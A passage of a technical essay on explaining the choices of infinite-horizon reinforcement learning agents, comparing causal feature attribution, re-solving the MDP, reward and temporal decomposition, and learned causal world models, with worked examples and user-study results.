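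This suggests that people will accept a longer explanation if the extra facts are relevant. However, the study compared methods rather than lengths, and its longer example still contained only three facts. A preference for an explanation also does not show that it is correct.

Participants also ranked explanations based on future states above those based on rewards or transition probabilities. So "the right path leads to a valuable state" may be a good first answer at the fork. If the listener then asks why that state is valuable, we need a model that still contains the late reward to answer.

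## Explanations that need no unrolling

We can answer several kinds of question about an infinite-horizon agent without unrolling its calculation. We can take the finished policy as given and find which features of the state it responds to. We can also solve the infinite-horizon problem again after a change, or break the forecast behind an action into parts. Some of these methods find causes of the agent's choice, while others only describe its consequences.

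### Features of the present state

Nashed and colleagues' three-layer graph for state features takes the policy as given, so it has no future steps to cut off. For discrete states, its results are exact even if the policy is poor or came from an infinite-horizon problem.

Suppose the workshop's machine can be cool, warm or hot, and the workshop has either few or many orders. The agent has solved its infinite-horizon problem and arrived at this policy:

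| Temperature | Few orders | Many orders |
|---|---|---|
| Cool | Run gently | Run hard |
| Warm | Run gently | Run gently |
| Hot | Stop | Stop |

The machine is warm, there are few orders, and the agent runs the machine gently. To find out why, Mean RESP tests one candidate cause at a time. It first changes only the candidate, then also sets one other feature, then two, and stops as soon as the agent's action changes.

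Temperature passes without any other change, because the agent would stop if the machine were hot. Hot is one of three possible temperatures, so temperature gets a score of 1/3.

The number of orders makes no difference while the machine is warm, so the algorithm also has to set the temperature:

- Cool: the agent still runs the machine gently with few orders, as the definition requires, but runs it hard with many. One of the two possible order levels changes the action, which adds 1/2.
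- Warm: the agent runs the machine gently either way, which adds nothing.
- Hot: the agent stops even with few orders. This setting undoes the action by itself, so it doesn't count.

The algorithm divides the total by 3, the number of settings it tried, and by 2, which is one plus the number of extra features it set. The score for orders is therefore (1/2) / (3 · 2) = 1/12.

Both features are causes under the 2005 version of the definition. Under Halpern's modified version, only temperature is a cause, because we can't set the machine to cool when it was in fact warm.

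The scores also depend on how the modeler splits each feature into values. If the modeler split "hot" into "hot" and "very hot", and the agent stopped in both cases, the score for temperature would rise from 1/3 to 1/2 even though the agent's behavior had not changed. Nashed and colleagues treat dividing by the number of values as optional and say there is no first-principles reason to prefer one way of scoring over another.

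Temperature and orders together score 1/2 because three of the six combinations change the action. They aren't an actual cause, since temperature alone passes the test, but they would come first in a list sorted by score unless such sets were removed beforehand.

This kind of explanation can refer to the future without containing future steps. In one scene from Nashed and colleagues' case study, a robot two steps from breaking down goes left, and the time to failure has the highest score (0.85). If the robot went directly to goal 2, it would break down on the way. Because the time to failure is part of the state, testing it only requires looking up another entry in the policy.

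Large policies have too many entries to check, so Nashed and colleagues also give a version that samples them. It never reports something that isn't a cause, but it can miss a cause. After $n$ samples, the chance of missing a cause with score $\rho$ is at most $(1-\rho)^n$. For the orders, this bound is about 1.3% after 50 samples. The sampled version also works for neural networks, since it only needs the action the network picks.

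Nashed and colleagues compared two versions of the definition with Shapley values, which divide credit among inputs, on four test problems. The lists of top-ranked features differed by about 10 to 20% on average. So the method establishes causes of the action, but only relative to a particular definition of cause and a fixed policy. It doesn't explain why the policy prescribes gentle running for a warm machine.

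### Solving the problem again

For that we need to change a reward or a transition probability, solve the infinite-horizon problem again and see whether the action changes. This treats the agent's calculation as a single function from the parameters of the MDP to the best action. The discount factor can be one of these parameters, so we can count the impatience of the agent with $\gamma = 0.3$ as a cause of its hard running.

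At the fork, the truncated models with 46 steps gave wrong answers near the threshold. Solving the problem again gives correct answers, because the left path is worth 20, while the right path is worth 20.96 with a late reward of 1.75 and 19.76 with a late reward of 1.65.

The only error comes from the solver, and we can bound it. Suppose that applying the Bellman equation once more to the computed values changes none of them by more than $\delta$. Then no value is off by more than $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, and the action that looks best really is best if it leads by more than

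$$\frac{2\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the workshop, gentle running leads by 5, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ any $\delta$ below about 0.28 is small enough. The solver has to be more accurate closer to the point where the agent would switch. But we can make $\delta$ as small as we like, and we never have to decide what a state is worth at a cutoff.

Mean RESP can use these solutions in place of the entries in a policy. If running the machine hard can earn 10 or 12 and break it with probability 0.5 or 0.3, each of the four combinations is a problem to solve. The agent's choice changes only if both values change, so the actual reward and the actual risk each get a score of 1/8.

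Solving the process again also shows when a probability stops mattering. In one of the robot scenes, chance decides which of two squares the robot reaches when it goes left. Nashed and colleagues report that when goal 2 is worth −50, the probabilities for going left and those for going right are both causes of the robot going left. When goals 1 and 2 are both worth 80, only the probabilities for going right are a cause.

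This method establishes causes, but it doesn't show how they work. We learn that the agent would have gone left with a late reward of 1.65, but not which later states became less valuable. We also have to assume that the agent would have solved the changed problem correctly. This is reasonable for a planner that computes its policy from an explicit model. But a neural network trained by trial and error would have to be retrained with the new reward, and might end up with a different policy by chance. Nashed and colleagues say such queries aren't possible for a network, because its model of the world isn't available in an interpretable form.

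### Splitting the value by source of reward

Rewards often have several components, such as income and repair costs. In 2019, Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed giving each component its own value, a method known as reward decomposition. If $r_k$ is component $k$ of the reward, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards is

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_k Q_k^\pi(s,a), \qquad Q_k^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_{k,t}\right].$$

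The parts add up exactly because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. For the original workshop, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and gentle running after the first shift, they are:

| First shift | Income | Repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Hard | 61.3 | −6.3 | 55 |

Running the machine hard once would earn 1.3 more points, but the expected loss from the repair is 6.3 points. These figures cover infinitely many steps, yet they are easy to read.

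Later methods split the value differently. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. Yau and colleagues (2020) estimate how often the agent can expect to encounter each state and action. Lin and colleagues (2021) let users choose the outcomes that interest them and have the agent predict its value from those. In the workshop, starting with a hard shift gives discounted counts of 1 hard shift, 0.45 repairs and 8.55 gentle shifts. Multiplying these by their rewards of 10, −14 and 6 and adding the results gives 55 again.

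In the workshop, we can read a large component as a cause. The repair enters the total 0.45 times, so hard running would be better if a repair subtracted less than 1.3/0.45, or about 2.9 points. Solving the problem again gives the same threshold.

Removing a reward from the sum doesn't always show what the robot would do without that reward. Going left to repair itself forever is worth 200 points, all from repairs, while going right is worth 60. If we remove the repair reward from the sum, going left is worth 0, so it seems the robot should go right. But if the robot solved the problem again without the repair reward, it would still go left, because it could enter goal 1 there for 80 points. The repair reward therefore fails the but-for test, even though it supplies the entire value of going left.

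The decomposition gives the wrong answer here because it holds the agent's later behavior fixed, while a change in reward can alter that behavior. It accounts exactly for the forecast under the current policy, but to find out whether a component is a cause, we have to change it and solve the MDP again.

### Splitting the value by time

Even with a separate value for each component, we can't tell when the agent expects its rewards. Ruggeri and colleagues address this with Temporal Policy Decomposition. The user chooses an outcome $o$, which can be a reward or an event such as a breakdown. The expected future outcome after $h$ steps is

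$$O_h^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[o(s_h,a_h,s_{h+1}) \mid s_0=s,\; a_0=a,\; \pi\big].$$

If the outcome is an event, counted as 1 when it happens and 0 otherwise, this is the probability that it happens at that step. If the outcome is the reward, multiplying each term by $\gamma^h$ and adding them all up gives the value. In the workshop, the expected rewards are:

| First shift | Step 0 | Step 1 | Each later step |
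|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Hard | 10 | −4 | 6 |

Hard running gains 4 points immediately and loses 10 on average at the next step, where there is an even chance of a repair. After discounting, the difference is 4 − 9 = −5. The outcomes of the two actions differ only in the first two steps, even though the horizon is infinite.

In general, Ruggeri and colleagues calculate outcomes only for the first $H$ steps. For outcomes between −1 and 1, the part they leave out is at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. Truncation has the same bound, but here only the forecast stops after $H$ steps. The agent in the forecast still follows its actual policy, so it does not act as if step $H$ were the last. For the agent that can stay for 1 point per step or leave for 5, the forecast therefore never includes a departure, however small $H$ is.

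A short forecast can still omit the reason for a choice. At the fork, a five-step forecast shows rewards of 1 on the left and 0 on the right, which makes going right look like a mistake. With $\gamma = 0.95$, even a 30-step forecast can leave out 4.3 of a possible 20 points of discounted reward.

Ruggeri and colleagues learn the forecasts from experience using a method by De Asis and colleagues (2020), which estimates the total outcome over one step, then over two steps, and so on. Each total depends only on the next state's total over one fewer step, so no total depends on itself. Subtracting one total from the next and undoing the discounting gives the outcome at a single step. The agent can learn from actions its policy wouldn't take, which makes it possible to compare the chosen action with an alternative.

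The test case for the method is a simulated taxi that has to pick up a passenger and drop them off without running out of fuel. On each move, the taxi uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic. It gets 10 points for the pickup and 20 for the drop-off, and loses 100 if it runs out of fuel.

With 10 units of fuel, the taxi will probably make the pickup at step 4 or 5 and the drop-off at step 9 or 10, without refueling. With 9 units, it will probably refuel first and make the drop-off between steps 23 and 29. Since the policy is the same in both cases, this comparison shows that one unit of fuel changes the taxi's plan, but not whether it changes the taxi's first action.

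Ruggeri and colleagues also compared going south with going east when the taxi was in another state. Going south would probably lead to a pickup at step 2 and a drop-off at step 7, but with about a 0.5 chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Going east meant refueling first. The risk of running out was similar in the end, but the eastern route took longer and cost more, so going south was clearly ahead by step 29.

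To check the learned forecasts, Ruggeri and colleagues computed exact ones for every state the taxi met in 10,000 episodes. The mean squared errors were below 0.0006, a typical error of about two percentage points. The largest errors were between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions the taxi chose and up to 0.78 for actions it didn't choose. They conclude that the explanations are reliable. That conclusion seems right for most states, but a comparison with a rejected action could occasionally be badly wrong.

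The forecasts do contain one kind of causal information. Comparing south with east means changing the action and following the consequences, so exact forecasts give the action's average effects on later events. They don't establish which of these effects the choice depended on. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest, for instance, that an engineer could adjust the penalty for running out of fuel to encourage refueling at 10 units. The engineer would have to retrain the taxi to find out whether a higher penalty would have that result.

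### Learned causal world models

A forecast gives the probability of a drop-off but not the chain of events that leads to it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) construct such chains from a causal model that an agent learns from experience. Earlier work by Madumal and colleagues needed experts to supply the causal graph and could handle only finitely many actions.

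The method starts with statistical tests on recorded transitions. A present variable or action becomes a parent of a next-step variable if the two remain dependent given all the other present variables. Neural networks then learn the equations, with weights that show how much each parent matters under a given action. To explain an action, Yu and colleagues simulate the most likely course of events for $H$ steps, draw the arrows between successive steps, and keep the paths that lead to rewards.

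These are event graphs, so their arrows run forward in time and don't need a last step. But a chain can include only rewards that arrive within $H$ steps, and both published examples have four steps. In one, a lunar lander fires its engines, which changes its velocities and then its angle and distance from the target. In the other, a player in a version of the strategy game StarCraft II builds a supply depot, which allows the player to build barracks, which produce marines. The only reward is for new marines, so the chain gives a sensible reason for building a depot that earns nothing itself. At the fork, a four-step chain would end long before the late reward.

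Following only the most likely course can also hide the main reason for a choice. The workshop's machine most likely survives a brisk shift, in which case a brisk shift followed by gentle ones returns 62, compared with 60 for gentle running. But the agent prefers gentle running because the possible breakdown lowers the expected return of the brisk option to 58.4. A chain based on the most likely course would leave out the breakdown. Ruggeri and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier method by van der Waa and colleagues.

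Yu and colleagues tested the learned arrows in a simple environment with misleading correlations. Their method identified 99.3% of the dependencies correctly, compared with 97.0% when they learned a separate graph for each action and 90.0% when they relied on the networks' weights alone.

In the more realistic problems, some arrows were missing. The StarCraft model had no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, although more workers do collect more money. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent building too few workers during training for the effect to show. The lander's model had no causes for coming to rest, which they take as a sign that coming to rest isn't important to the policy. That inference is weak, because an arrow can also be missing for lack of data.

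When the arrows are right, the chains show how an action can affect rewards, but not that the agent acted for the sake of those rewards, because the model doesn't compute the agent's choice from them. Yu and colleagues argue that their explanations are more faithful when the agent also trains on the causal model, as it did in StarCraft. The model's mistakes can then influence the policy as well as the explanation. But to find out whether a reward was a cause of the choice, one would still have to change that reward and retrain the agent.

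### Which explanations people prefer

Nashed and colleagues ran two online studies with their simulated self-driving car. In the first, 189 people ranked seven explanations for each of three clips. Four of the explanations came from the causal method, one for each part of the MDP. The other three came from earlier methods based on rules of thumb, by Elizalde and colleagues (state features), Khan and colleagues (rewards) and Wang and colleagues (transition probabilities).

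Participants ranked explanations based on state features highest, then those based on future states, with rewards and transition probabilities tied for last. But this comparison favored state features, because Nashed and colleagues counted only each participant's favorite explanation of each kind, and there were two based on state features but only one based on future states. When they compared the seven methods individually, the causal explanations based on state features and on future states tied for first.

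Elizalde's rule of thumb came next, ahead of the causal explanations based on rewards and transition probabilities. People evidently cared about the kind of information an explanation gave, as well as how the method had found it.

The second study had 199 participants and used only causal explanations. Half the design concerned passengers, who had no control over the car, and half concerned drivers, who could signal that they wanted to take over. Each participant watched eight clips, each with one explanation. They rated on a five-point scale whether the explanation increased their trust, whether it increased their understanding and whether it was necessary.

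Passengers and drivers differed significantly only in their ratings of explanations based on future states (p = 0.005). The difference for rewards was suggestive but not significant (p = 0.06). The most common answer overall was "somewhat agree", and the three ratings were strongly correlated (0.64 to 0.69). Drivers also said whether they would take over after reading each explanation. They wanted to take over least often after explanations based on state features and apparently most often after those based on rewards. In neither study did preferences vary with age, gender or how often people drove.

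People like explanations based on state features, which are also exact for an infinite horizon. But their ratings aren't evidence that an explanation is correct. Participants saw a short clip and a sentence that began "The car" and gave reasons after "because", even when the method behind it made no causal claim. They had no access to the car's policy or rewards, so they could judge whether a reason was plausible but not whether it was true. An explanation that discourages drivers from taking over could be harmful if the car is making a mistake.

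Nashed and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported trust is an unreliable measure and that their simulation wasn't very realistic. They leave to future work whether explanations give people a more accurate idea of how the agent plans. One could test this by asking participants what the car would do in a slightly different situation. Testing whether the explanation itself is correct doesn't require participants. If the car supposedly changed lanes because the right lane was empty, we can put another car in that lane and see what the policy does.
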